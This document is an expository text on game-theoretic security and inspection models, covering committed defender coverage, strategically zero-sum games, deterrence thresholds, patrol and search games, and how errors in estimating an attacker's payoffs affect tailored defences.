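The attacker never wants to attack target 3 or 4, because he gets at least 2 elsewhere. So in simultaneous play the defender always protects targets 1 and 2. The attacker then attacks target 2, where he gets 3 and the defender gets −2.

Under commitment she would much rather have him attack target 1. If she protects targets 1 and 2 with probability $p$, he expects $5-3p$ from attacking target 1 and $4-p$ from attacking target 2. These are equal at $p=1/2$, and any more protection would send him to target 2. She therefore protects targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 3 and 4 otherwise, even though he will never attack 3 or 4. He attacks target 1, which gives her 9.5 and him 3.5, although she could have held him to 3.

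In this game, the best coverage for the defender to commit to depends on both players' payoffs. If we swap her payoffs at targets 1 and 2, she wants the attacker to choose target 2, so she always protects the pair.

If the guard could sometimes leave target 1 unprotected, her two aims would no longer conflict. She could protect target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would then expect 3 at either target and, under the tie rule, attack target 1, giving her about 9.67. Protecting target 1 more often would also limit him to 3, but he would then attack target 2. Her own payoffs can therefore still matter for choosing among several attacker-minimax defences.

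Such conflicts seem to be rare when the attacker can strike only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When each schedule included two or three targets and guards had to cover all of them, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a best committed coverage that was not also an equilibrium coverage. This share fell to zero as they added more schedules. They consider this encouraging for air marshals, who have a great many tours to choose from, most of them pairs of flights. But the payoffs and schedules in these games were random, unlike those in real flight networks.

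A defender can't avoid the difficulty of scheduling by ignoring the attacker's payoffs. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that for any given set of possible guard assignments, a fast method for any one of three problems yields a fast method for the others: solving a zero-sum security game, finding the best committed coverage, and finding the best or worst equilibrium for the defender.

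### Attackers who strike several targets

The results are much weaker if the attacker can strike more than one target at once. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has only one guard. She loses 11 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. She loses 3 from an attack on target 2 or 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker gets 3 from attacking target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. He gets 2 from attacking either of the others if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

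If the attacker strikes two targets and can see the defender's coverage, her best coverages of targets 1, 2 and 3 are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three targets are then equally attractive to him, so he strikes targets 2 and 3 under the tie rule, and she loses 5 on average.

If he cannot see her coverage, she can no longer deter him from attacking target 1. Guarding it would save her only 1 when he attacks it, whereas guarding target 2 or 3, each of which he attacks half the time, would save her 1.5 on average. In the only equilibrium, she leaves target 1 unguarded and divides the guard equally between the other two. He always attacks target 1 and one of the others, and she loses 12.5. Her equilibrium coverage no longer minimises his best payoff, since he gets 4 in total and the coverages of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would have held him to 10/3.

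The proof fails at the rescaling step. Here the attacker would attack target 1 only half the time under the rescaled probabilities, which is not a best response when target 1 is unguarded and clearly his favourite.

When an attacker can hit several targets, equilibria of the simultaneous game are easy to compute, but finding the best coverage to commit to is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), which applies security games to checking quantum computations, cites Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr for this result.

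### When the payoffs are exactly opposed

The defender can do without the attacker's payoffs if they are a positive rescaling of her own with the sign reversed. For every outcome, this means that

$$U_a = -\alpha\,U_d+\beta, \qquad \alpha>0.$$

The attacker's best payoff is then as low as possible exactly when her own worst payoff is as high as possible:

$$\min_c\max_t U_a(t,c) = \beta-\alpha\,\max_c\min_t U_d(t,c).$$

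The maximin and attacker-minimax defences are therefore the same, and the defender doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Suppose that in the running example the attacker gets 10 for any success and −30, −70 or −110 if the guard stops him at target 1, 2 or 3. These are the defender's payoffs multiplied by −40, plus 10, so the best coverages are again 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) proved that two players always have opposite preferences only if their payoffs are related in this way. Game theorists had relied on this claim since at least 1957, but according to Khan and colleagues, the first proof, for games with finitely many actions, appeared only in 2009.

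"Always" has to include preferences between random outcomes. Suppose that the attacker in the running example gets 0 for a success and −1, −2 or −10 if the guard stops him at target 1, 2 or 3. He then ranks the definite outcomes in the reverse of the defender's order. But he fears the guard at target 3 far more than she would expect from her own payoffs, so very little coverage deters him there. The attacker-minimax coverages are about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, compared with 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 for maximin. The defender therefore has to know both that whatever is better for her is worse for him and that the differences between outcomes are in the same proportion for both of them.

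### Games that are equivalent to zero-sum games

Some games that are not zero-sum can be turned into zero-sum games without changing the best responses. A player's preferences among her own strategies stay the same if we add to her payoff an amount that depends only on what the other player does. For example, in simultaneous play, giving the defender a bonus whenever the attacker chooses target 2 gives her no reason to move her guard.

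Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied the games that become zero-sum after changes of this kind. They showed that these are exactly the games in which the players cannot do better by coordinating, for instance through a mediator, than in an equilibrium that uses every strategy. A game with payoff tables $A$ and $B$ belongs to this class exactly when there are positive weights $u$ and $v$ such that every entry of $uA+vB$ is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) confirms that games with exactly opposed payoffs are in this class.

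If security games in general belonged to it too, Korzhyk and colleagues could have used known results instead of a new proof. They show that the running example does not. With rows for the guard's position and columns for the attacker's target, the weighted sum is

$$uA+vB=\begin{pmatrix} u & v & v\\ v & 2u & v\\ v & v & 3u\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the off-diagonal entries are equal, which is possible only if the three row numbers are the same and the three column numbers are the same. The diagonal entries would then also be equal, so $u=2u=3u$. This makes $u$ zero, but the weights have to be positive.

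The best defence can depend on the attacker's payoffs when the defender's gain from protecting a target, $\Delta_d(t)$, is not in the same ratio to the attacker's loss, $\Delta_a(t)$, at every target. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that a security game is strategically zero-sum if $\Delta_d(t)/\Delta_a(t)$ has the same value $\lambda$ at every target. In their model, the defender places sensors along the links of a network, and the attacker chooses routes to one or more targets. If the attacker can take only one route, the rescaling argument shows that his equilibrium payoff is the lowest the defender can hold him to. If he can attack several targets at once, this result still holds when the ratio is constant, because no rescaling is needed. In the example with two simultaneous attacks, the ratios were 1/2, 3/2 and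 3/2, so this condition was not met.

A constant ratio does not allow the defender to ignore the attacker's payoffs, as another game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows. There are two targets and one guard, and each cell again lists the payoffs with and without a guard:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Attacker | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |

Guarding either target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there by 1 and lowers the attacker's by 1, so the ratio of her gain to his loss is constant and the game is strategically zero-sum. But both players are better off if he attacks target 2, wherever the guard is. The defender's maximin strategy is to always guard target 1, because an attack there would leave her worse off than an attack on target 2. The attacker then chooses target 2, and she gets 2. If she knew his payoffs, she would guard target 2 and get 3.

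Ruling this out also requires $U_d+\lambda U_a$ to be the same at every target. In this game, the sum is 1 at target 1 and 5 at target 2. Lin and colleagues let the attacker stay at home, which gives both players 0, so in their model the sum must be 0 everywhere. They call this the weighted zero-sum case. The defender's payoff is then always $-\lambda$ times the attacker's, and she expects the same from commitment as from simultaneous play. The tie rule makes no difference either, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. If the ratio is constant but the sums differ, committing gains her at most the difference between the largest and smallest sums over all the attacks he could make.

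## Why is it sometimes enough to know that the attacker wants to avoid detection?

A defender can ignore the attacker's payoffs if they are exactly opposed to her own. This is always the case when an attack can end in only two ways and the players disagree about which is better.

Suppose the attacker gets $G$ if he escapes detection and a smaller amount $L$ if he doesn't. If $D$ is the probability of detection, he expects

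$$U_a = G - D\,(G-L).$$

Since $G-L$ is positive, he prefers whichever option has the lowest $D$. A smuggler who stands to make a million and a hiker who wants to avoid a small entrance fee would therefore choose the same path across a guarded border. The defender gets $H$ if she detects the attack and a smaller amount $K$ if she doesn't, so her expected payoff is $K + D\,(H-K)$ and she wants $D$ as high as possible. They are in effect playing a zero-sum game over $D$, which she can solve without knowing $G$ or $L$.

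The argument holds even if being caught doesn't hurt the attacker. A terrorist may gain from the publicity of a failed attack, but if he would gain more from a successful one, he still wants the lowest $D$.

The argument doesn't apply to the running example because, although the attacker only cares whether he succeeds, the defender cares which target she saves. If stopping an attack were worth the same to her at every target, coverage of 1/3 on each target would be both her maximin and her attacker-minimax defence.

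### Inspections and false alarms

In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether someone, such as a state, a company or a passenger, is following the rules. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the first serious studies date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms control inspections.

Inspectors often have to rely on imprecise measurements. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) studies the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes on nuclear material. An inspector adds a plant's net deliveries to its opening stock to work out how much material should be there, and then measures how much there is. Measurement errors mean that the two figures nearly always differ, even when nothing is missing, so she raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds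 a threshold.

She can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is an alarm when the plant's operator is honest, and a missed detection, which is no alarm when he has diverted material. Their probabilities are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively, so the detection probability is $1-\beta$. If she lowers the threshold, she misses fewer diversions but raises more false alarms. She could detect every diversion by always raising an alarm, so the detection probability means little unless we also know the false-alarm rate.

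Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. As Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) explain in *Inspection and crime prevention*, they split the problem into two games. In one of these games, the operator has already decided to cheat and the inspector has fixed her false-alarm rate. An alarm will either go off or not, so the two-outcome argument applies. She chooses a test $\delta$, he chooses a way of cheating $\omega$, and the result is

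$$\beta(\alpha) = \min_{\delta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\beta(\delta,\omega),$$

where she considers only tests with false-alarm rate $\alpha$. This formula contains no payoffs. They matter only in the other game, in which she chooses $\alpha$ and he decides whether to cheat.

### The best test for missing material

Avenhaus and Zamir consider an operator who needs a certain amount of material and can take it all in one accounting period or spread it over several. The inspector could look for a large discrepancy in a single period or for small ones that add up.

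If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector's best test is to add up the discrepancies from all the periods and compare the total with a threshold. Every plan removes the same total, so this test detects every plan with the same probability. With two periods, the operator's best plan is to take half in each if the measurements are equally precise, and more in the less precise period if they are not. No other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect this plan, so neither player can improve. Surprisingly, the inspector does not use the stock measurements between periods, because they cancel out of the total.

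Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the total measurement error, as a multiple of the amount the operator needs. The detection probability is then

$$1-\beta(\alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, she detects a diversion about 26 per cent of the time. These numbers depend on her instruments and the amount he needs, but not on what he would gain or what punishment he would face.

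If the defender fixes the false-alarm rate, she also doesn't need to know how likely the attacker is to cheat. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) makes this point about a defender who has to decide whether an outsider is an attacker. If she instead wants to minimise her average loss from false alarms and missed attacks, she has to start with a probability that the outsider is an attacker.

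The separation works only because a diversion has just two outcomes. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a two-period game in which early detection is valuable and the operator can stop halfway if the first discrepancy looks suspicious. The inspector may catch the operator early or late, with all of the material or only some of it. The best test now depends on the payoffs for these outcomes, and the equations become so complex that Avenhaus and Zamir had to solve them numerically.

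### Will he attack at all?

So far, the attacker has always attacked. If he can also stay at home, there is a third outcome, and his payoffs matter again.

Suppose he gets 0 for staying at home, gains $g$ from an undetected attack and pays a penalty $p$ for a detected one. He prefers to stay at home if

$$(1-D)\,g - D\,p < 0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad D > \frac{g}{g+p}.$$

This is the deterrence threshold. If the penalty is 20, she needs a detection probability of 0.2 to deter him when his gain is 5, and 1/3 when his gain is 10. At exactly these probabilities he is indifferent, so she needs slightly more to be sure of deterring him. Doubling both the gain and the penalty doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on their ratio.

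The defender can deter an attacker without knowing the exact ratio of his gain to his penalty. If she is confident that the gain is at most 10 and the penalty at least 20, a detection probability just above 1/3 deters every such attacker. Overestimating the ratio leads to some unnecessary inspections, while underestimating it may fail to deter him. For the terrorist who benefits even from a failed attack, the penalty $p$ is negative and the threshold is above 1, so detection cannot deter him. But she still knows that he will look for the lowest detection probability.

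The formula assumes that a detected attacker loses his gain. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), a detected offender keeps his gain but also incurs the penalty, so the threshold is $g/p$. With a penalty of 20, gains of 5 and 10 require detection probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. The original formula gives the same answer if its penalty is taken to be $p-g$, the offender's net loss from detection compared with staying honest.

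Fare dodging works in the same way. Avenhaus considers a passenger who can buy a ticket for a fare $f$ or risk a fine $b$. He has no reason to dodge if inspectors check him with probability at least $f/b$, which is one trip in twenty if the fare is 3 and the fine is 60. The figures for Munich roughly matched this formula. Even so, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. A model that uses the planned frequency of checks would then overestimate $D$ for these habitual dodgers, whom the checks are supposed to deter.

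Detection also depends on how reliable each inspection is. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, an inspection catches a violator with probability $\lambda$, so the inspector must inspect with probability $g/[\lambda(g+p)]$. For a gain $g$ of 5 and a penalty $p$ of 20, this is 20 per cent if inspections never fail and 40 per cent if they fail half the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that handle personal data. A company complies if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the loss from being caught. In one example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a deficiency in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. The probability of finding a given deficiency is $0.8 \times 8/20 = 0.32$ in one audit and about 0.69 over three. If detection would cost the company 20, one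 audit deters it from leaving a deficiency that saves it less than 6.4, and three audits deter it if the total saving is less than about 13.7.

### Choosing the false-alarm rate

The nuclear inspector can use the deterrence threshold to choose her false-alarm rate. If a false alarm costs an honest operator $h$, he expects $-h\alpha$ from honesty rather than 0, and the detection probability that makes him indifferent becomes

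$$1-\beta(\alpha) = \frac{g+h\alpha}{g+p}.$$

She needs a higher detection probability than before because false alarms make honesty less attractive.

Suppose that false alarms don't affect the attacker's payoff, that $\sigma$ is 1, and that the penalty is 20. If the attacker's gain is 5, the defender needs a detection probability of 0.2 and must accept a false-alarm rate of about 3.3 per cent. If his gain is 10, she needs a detection probability of 1/3, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 7.6 per cent. In both cases she adds up the discrepancies from all the periods. Only the alarm threshold changes, from about 1.84 to about 1.43 times the amount he needs.

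Whether the inspector can commit to a false-alarm rate also matters. If she can't, there is no equilibrium in which the operator is always honest. She would have no reason to raise alarms against an operator who never cheated, and he would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that if she can credibly announce the rate in advance, in equilibrium she announces the one that makes the operator indifferent between cheating and behaving legally, and he behaves legally.

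Without commitment, harsher penalties can reduce how often the police enforce the law without reducing how often people break it, an argument Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute to George Tsebelis. As in simultaneous security games, each side's equilibrium probabilities keep the other side indifferent between its options. When the penalty is higher, the police need fewer inspections to keep potential offenders indifferent, while the crime rate depends on the police's own costs and rewards. This holds only if the police gain nothing from the higher penalty. If they keep the fines, as in the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, higher fines reduce crime.

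An attacker can't always decide whether to attack separately from how to attack. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) adds a deterrence threshold to a contest between an attacker and a defender. If the threshold is low enough, the defender can deter the attacker. If it is high enough, he can safely use an equilibrium strategy from the game without the threshold. Between these levels, some games have no equilibrium.

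### Patrols and searches

The two-outcome argument also applies to a guard who has to walk from place to place. In *Patrolling games* (2011), Alpern, Morton and Papadaki study an attacker who needs several uninterrupted periods in one room, for example to steal a painting. The guard wins if she enters the room during that time, and otherwise the attacker wins. The value of the game is the probability that she intercepts him when both play as well as possible.

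Suppose a museum has $n$ rooms in a ring and a theft takes $m$ periods, where $m$ is less than $n$. The guard can start in a random room and keep walking in the same direction. She visits $m$ different rooms during the theft, so she catches the thief with probability $m/n$ whichever room he chooses. She can't do better, because he can fix a time and choose a room at random, and she can reach at most $m$ rooms during the theft.

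With six rooms and a theft that takes three periods, the guard catches the thief half the time. If the same rooms lie along a corridor and her shift lasts five periods, Alpern and colleagues show that her chance of catching him falls to 3/8. The thief should then avoid the second room from each end, because a guard who checks an end room also has to pass through the room next to it.

Alpern and colleagues assume that an attack will happen, but point out that their game can be part of a larger deterrence game, as in the work on inspections. With a penalty of 20, the guard in the ring deters thieves whose gain is less than 20, and the guard in the corridor deters those whose gain is less than 12. A guard can work out the best patrol in either building without knowing these gains.

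Some hiding places are easier to escape from than others. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) describes a game that Gal and Casas introduced to study predators and prey, but which could also apply to the pursuit of a terrorist. A searcher looks in a limited number of places, and if the fugitive is in one of them, she captures him with a probability that depends on the place. Suppose she can search only one of three places, with capture probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. She should search them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives her a 1/6 chance of capturing him wherever he hides. She needs to know the capture probabilities, but not how much he values his freedom.

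Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, consider attacks that go on doing damage until a patroller finds them, such as a hidden listening device. The patroller wants to minimise the expected detection time at the location where it is longest. If she can move between locations instantly, she should divide her effort in inverse proportion to the detection rate at each. With detection rates of 1, 1 and 2, she spends 40, 40 and 20 per cent of her effort at the three locations and takes 2.5 time units on average to find an attacker at any of them. If each journey takes one time unit and she visits the locations in a fixed cycle, the best average she can achieve is about 4.7.

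Time to detection can take many values, so this model needs a stronger assumption than the museum game. Expected time is the right measure for an attacker whose gain grows steadily while he stays hidden. But an attacker who needs a full week to copy a database gains nothing if he is detected after six days, and a different patrol might work better against him.

In computer networks, the two outcomes are often that an intruder reaches a critical machine or that he doesn't. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, use the probability that he reaches it as the only payoff. The defender chooses where to place a limited number of detectors. Her best choice depends on how quickly the intruder moves and how much he knows about the detectors, so Kouam and Rass solve separate versions of the game for an intruder who knows their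 positions, one who has partial information and one who knows nothing. The defender needs to know which machines he might be after, but not how much he values them.

### When targets differ in value

The two-outcome argument fails if success is worth more to the attacker at some targets than at others, because he may then accept a higher risk of detection to attack a more valuable target. Alpern and colleagues assume that all the paintings in a museum are worth the same. They say that different values are easy to add to the model, but that the resulting model is difficult to solve by hand beyond simple results. Mellor and colleagues also note that a patroller may need a new objective if some locations are more important than others.

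Take the three targets and one guard of the running example, but suppose that the attacker can stay at home for a payoff of 0 and pays a penalty of 20 if the guard catches him. Coverage of 1/3 at each target deters him if he would gain less than 10 from any of them, even if the defender has no idea which he prefers. Now suppose he would gain 5 at targets 1 and 2 but 20 at target 3. With equal coverage he expects

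$$\frac{2}{3}\times 20-\frac{1}{3}\times 20\approx 6.7$$

from attacking target 3, so he no longer stays at home.

The deterrence thresholds are now 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. They add up to 0.9, so one guard can still deter him if the defender knows his gains. If she knows only that one target is worth 20 to him, and not which one, she needs coverage of at least 0.5 at all three, which would take one and a half guards.

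## What does a wrong guess about the attacker cost?

With only one guard, the defender in that last example may prefer to guess which target the attacker values at 20 and plan for that. But a defence tailored to a guess usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets and relies on him to choose the one that is best for her. A small error in the guess is then enough to make him attack a different target.

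### How a small error moves the attack

In the running example, a defender who guesses that the attacker values all three targets equally covers each with probability 1/3. The defender's payoff is 1 if the attacker attacks target 3, as the tie rule predicts.

If the attacker actually gets 1.1 instead of 1 from a success at target 1, he expects about 0.73 there and 0.67 elsewhere. He therefore attacks target 1, and the defender gets only 1/3. If she had known his payoffs, she would have chosen coverages of 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125. These make him indifferent again, and an attack on target 3 gives her 0.9375. Her regret is the difference between this 0.9375 and the 1/3 she gets, or about 0.60. The maximin defence would have given her 6/11, for a regret of about 0.39.

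Smaller errors do not cost her less. If he gets $1+e$ from a success at target 1, and $e$ is positive, her regret is

$$\frac{3}{3+2e}-\frac{1}{3},$$

which grows as $e$ shrinks. It is 0.60 for an error of 0.1 and 0.67 for an error of 0.001. Any preference for target 1, however slight, moves the attack there, while a well-informed defender could correct a slight preference almost for free.

Where the error lies matters much more than its size:

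| Attacker's real payoffs at uncovered targets 1, 2, 3 | Target he attacks under equal coverage | Defender's payoff, tailored to 1, 1, 1 | Defender's payoff, maximin | Defender's payoff if she had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1.1, 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | 1 or 2 | 0.33 or 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

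Only an attack on target 1 leaves her worse off than maximin would.

The defender can protect herself against small errors by taking more coverage away from target 3 than she needs to break the tie. With coverages of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, an attacker who matches her guess expects 0.64, 0.64 and 0.72. She gets 0.84 instead of 1, but he now switches to target 1 only if a success there is worth more than 1.125 to him. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) models this caution by letting the follower choose any reply that gives him within $\delta$ of his best payoff and having the leader plan for the one that hurts her most. The defender still has to decide how large an error to allow for, and methods based on ranges of payoffs address that choice.

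This insurance may not be available if guards must follow fixed schedules. In random games with 100 targets and one guard, Guo and colleagues found that the defender could make only 15 to 30 per cent of the targets the attacker's sole favourite, even though she knew his payoffs exactly. In one family of games with $n$ targets, the coverage that looks best under the tie rule guarantees her only $1/(n-1)$, while another guarantees 1/2.

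### How sure does the defender need to be?

The tailored defence can still be the better bet. Suppose it gives the defender $G$ if the attack comes where she planned and $L$ if it comes at the target where she does worst. If the attack comes where she planned with probability $q$, and otherwise at the worst target, tailoring beats the maximin value $v^*$ on average when

$$qG+(1-q)L>v^*, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad q>\frac{v^*-L}{G-L}.$$

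In the running example, $G$ is 1, $L$ is 1/3 and $v^*$ is 6/11, so $q$ must exceed 7/22, or about 0.32. A defender who thinks an attack on target 1 is twice as likely as one on target 3 should therefore still tailor if she cares about her average payoff rather than her worst case, though the margin is narrow.

Other guesses require more confidence. If she guesses that the attacker gets 2 from a success at target 1 and 1 elsewhere, her tailored coverages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. She then gets 0.6 from an attack on target 1 or 3 and 0.4 from an attack on target 2. Compared with maximin, she gains only about 0.05 in the first case and loses about 0.15 in the second, so she must be at least 73 per cent sure that the attack will not come at target 2. If she guesses that he gets 2 at target 2 and 1 elsewhere, she covers the targets with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. She then gets 1.2 from an attack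 on target 2 and 0.2 from an attack on target 1, so she needs a probability of only about 0.35 that the attack will come at target 2 rather than target 1.

A defender can easily overestimate these probabilities of where the attack will fall. She may be confident that her guess is roughly right, but under equal coverage a roughly right guess barely helps her predict which of the three targets the attacker will choose. If her errors are random and equally likely to favour each target, he chooses each a third of the time and she gets 2/3 on average. That is a third less than she planned for, though still more than 6/11.

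### Why tailored defences end in ties

Almost every game in which the leader needs to randomise has a dangerous tie like the one in the running example, as Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable*. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, and it is either stable and not randomised, or randomised and unstable.

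The leader's possible commitments fall into regions according to which reply is best for the follower. Within a region the follower's reply stays the same, so the leader's payoff changes linearly and is highest at a corner. A corner is either a commitment without randomisation or a point on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. The leader's payoffs from those two replies are equal only by coincidence, except in zero-sum games. There, a tie for the follower is also a tie for the leader, so it does the leader no harm.

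Bulinski and colleagues also show that the loss is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly random between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that her optimal commitment is randomised and that a tie broken against her lowers her payoff by at most $\Delta$ is no more than a constant times $\Delta/W$. They acknowledge von Stengel and Zamir's result that in almost all games some nearby commitment gives the leader almost as high a payoff without relying on the tie. But the closer she stays to the optimum, the less a careless or spiteful follower has to give up to hurt her.

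The theorem does not apply directly to security games because the entries in their payoff tables cannot vary independently. Each payoff depends only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded. The theorem's conclusion still holds in the running example.

In more general models, a slight change to the leader's commitment may not be enough to bring about the favourable reply. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives examples of this in games where players weigh risk as well as average payoffs, though it also shows that these games always have an equilibrium under the favourable tie rule.

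### Errors in random games

Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2010), in *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games*, reported that standard methods for computing tailored defences are "very sensitive to payoff uncertainty". Their longer paper, *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011), measures the effect in random games with five targets and one guard. At each target, each player got between 6 and 8 for the better outcome and between 2 and 4 for the worse one. The defender's estimates of the attacker's payoffs were right on average, but the true payoffs varied around them, following a uniform distribution in some games and a normal one in others. The researchers generated 100 games for each level of uncertainty and tested every coverage on 100,000 simulated attackers.

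They found that a defence tailored to the average payoffs did extremely badly, and in many cases did worse than covering all targets equally, which uses no information about anybody.

The payoff ranges show roughly how large the loss can be. Under equal coverage, the guard is at the attacked target a fifth of the time, so the defender gets about $3+0.2\times 4=3.8$ on average. In the games where all the attacker's payoffs were equally uncertain, every method averaged between 3.7 and 4.4, so careful planning could add at most about 0.6 to what equal coverage gives. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that tailoring to the averages came closer to equal coverage than to the methods that allowed for errors, which treat the attacker's payoffs as a continuous probability distribution.

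A further experiment varied the number of targets from 5 to 100, with one guard for every five targets and 30 games of each size. The standard deviation of each payoff was at most 0.5. Tailoring to the averages did somewhat better than equal coverage as the games grew, but the methods that allowed for errors still clearly beat both.

Kiekintveld and colleagues did not test maximin, but an example shows roughly how it would have done. Suppose the defender's payoffs from successful attacks on the five targets are 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6, and a guard adds 4 at any of them. Maximin then guarantees her 3.8, the same as equal coverage gives on average. In games like these, a defender with unbiased but imprecise estimates of the attacker's payoffs would often have done at least as well by ignoring those estimates.

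### Choosing among equally good coverages

Some of the loss can be avoided without weakening the defence if the guess is right, because many games have several tailored defences that are equally good in that case. Standard programs pick one of them arbitrarily. *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three targets and two guards. Each cell lists the payoff when the target is guarded, then the payoff when it is not.

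| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Attacker | 6, 9 | 6, 7 | 8, 10 |

The attacker gets 8 from target 3 even when a guard is always there. The defender keeps one guard at target 3 permanently and the other at target 1 at least a third of the time, so that target 1 is no more attractive than target 3. The attacker then attacks target 3, and the defender gets 6. This prediction is the same however the second guard spends the remaining time.

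The second guard's placement matters a great deal if something prevents the attacker from reaching target 3. For example, a terrorist may fail to get a ticket or a visa, or the airline may cancel the flight. If the second guard is always at target 1, the attacker turns to target 2, which is unguarded, and the defender's payoff is 2. If the guard instead spends three quarters of the time at target 1 and a quarter at target 2, the attacker is indifferent between the two targets. An and colleagues give the defender's payoff as 3.75, for an attack on target 1. That figure again relies on the tie rule, but even an attack on target 2 would give her 2.25.

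Restrictions on where guards can go make such waste more likely. In another example, two air marshals work at different airports, and each airport has two flights. Under the tie rule, the attacker chooses a flight at the second airport whatever the marshal at the first airport does, so a schedule that left the first marshal at home would count as optimal.

An and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among these coverages. The defender first maximises her payoff from an attack on the attacker's favourite target. Without giving any of that up, she then does the same for his second choice, his third, and so on until she has no coverage left. The researchers tested the rule on 100 random games per setting, with five guards, 10 to 20 targets and payoffs between 0 and 100. The refined coverage and the arbitrary one gave the defender the same payoff if the attacker took his favourite target, but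 the refined coverage was much better if he took his second to fifth choice.

The rule was designed for attackers who cannot reach some targets, but it also helped when small random errors were added to the attacker's payoffs. The errors had standard deviations of at most 1.5 on a scale of 100.

The rule makes no difference if there is only one optimal coverage. An and colleagues show that, when guards can move freely, there is only one unless some target would still tempt the attacker even with a guard permanently there. In the running example, the attacker gets 0 at a guarded target and expects 2/3 elsewhere, so equal coverage is the only tailored defence, and the defender cannot make it safer without doing worse against the attacker it was tailored to.

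### What if the attacker does not adapt?

In the cases so far, the attacker studies the defender's coverage and responds to it, but she can also be wrong about whether he responds at all. He may choose a city for his own reasons and attack it however well she protects it. Planners who assign each city a fixed probability of attack, as they would for earthquakes, in effect assume this kind of attacker.

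Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, compared the costs of the two possible mistakes. In their model, a government divides a budget among 47 American urban areas. They set the budget at $675 million, which is what the federal government gave these areas in counterterrorism grants in 2004. The value $x_i$ of an area is its expected property loss, which ranges from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. If the government spends $m_i$ million dollars on area $i$, an attack there succeeds with probability

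$$p_i=e^{-\lambda m_i},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much protection a dollar buys. At $\lambda=0.01$, spending $100 million on a city cuts the chance of success to 37 per cent.

An adaptive attacker observes the spending and strikes where the expected loss $p_ix_i$ is largest. A non-adaptive attacker strikes area $i$ with a fixed probability $h_i$ that the government knows. If $s$ is the probability that the attacker is non-adaptive, the government's expected loss is

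$$(1-s)\,\max_i p_i x_i \;+\; s\sum_i h_i\,p_i x_i .$$

The government could choose its spending to minimise this whole expression. Shan and Zhuang ask what happens if it instead wrongly assumes $s$ is 0 and plans only for an adaptive attacker, or wrongly assumes $s$ is 1 and plans only for a non-adaptive one.

Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and a non-adaptive attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. A government that is sure it faces this attacker spends about $400 million on New York and the rest on Chicago, which lowers the expected loss in either city to about $7.5 million. San Francisco gets nothing, so if the attacker is actually adaptive, he strikes there and causes a loss of $57 million. A government that is sure the attacker adapts spreads the money over six cities, and the expected loss in each is about $21 million.

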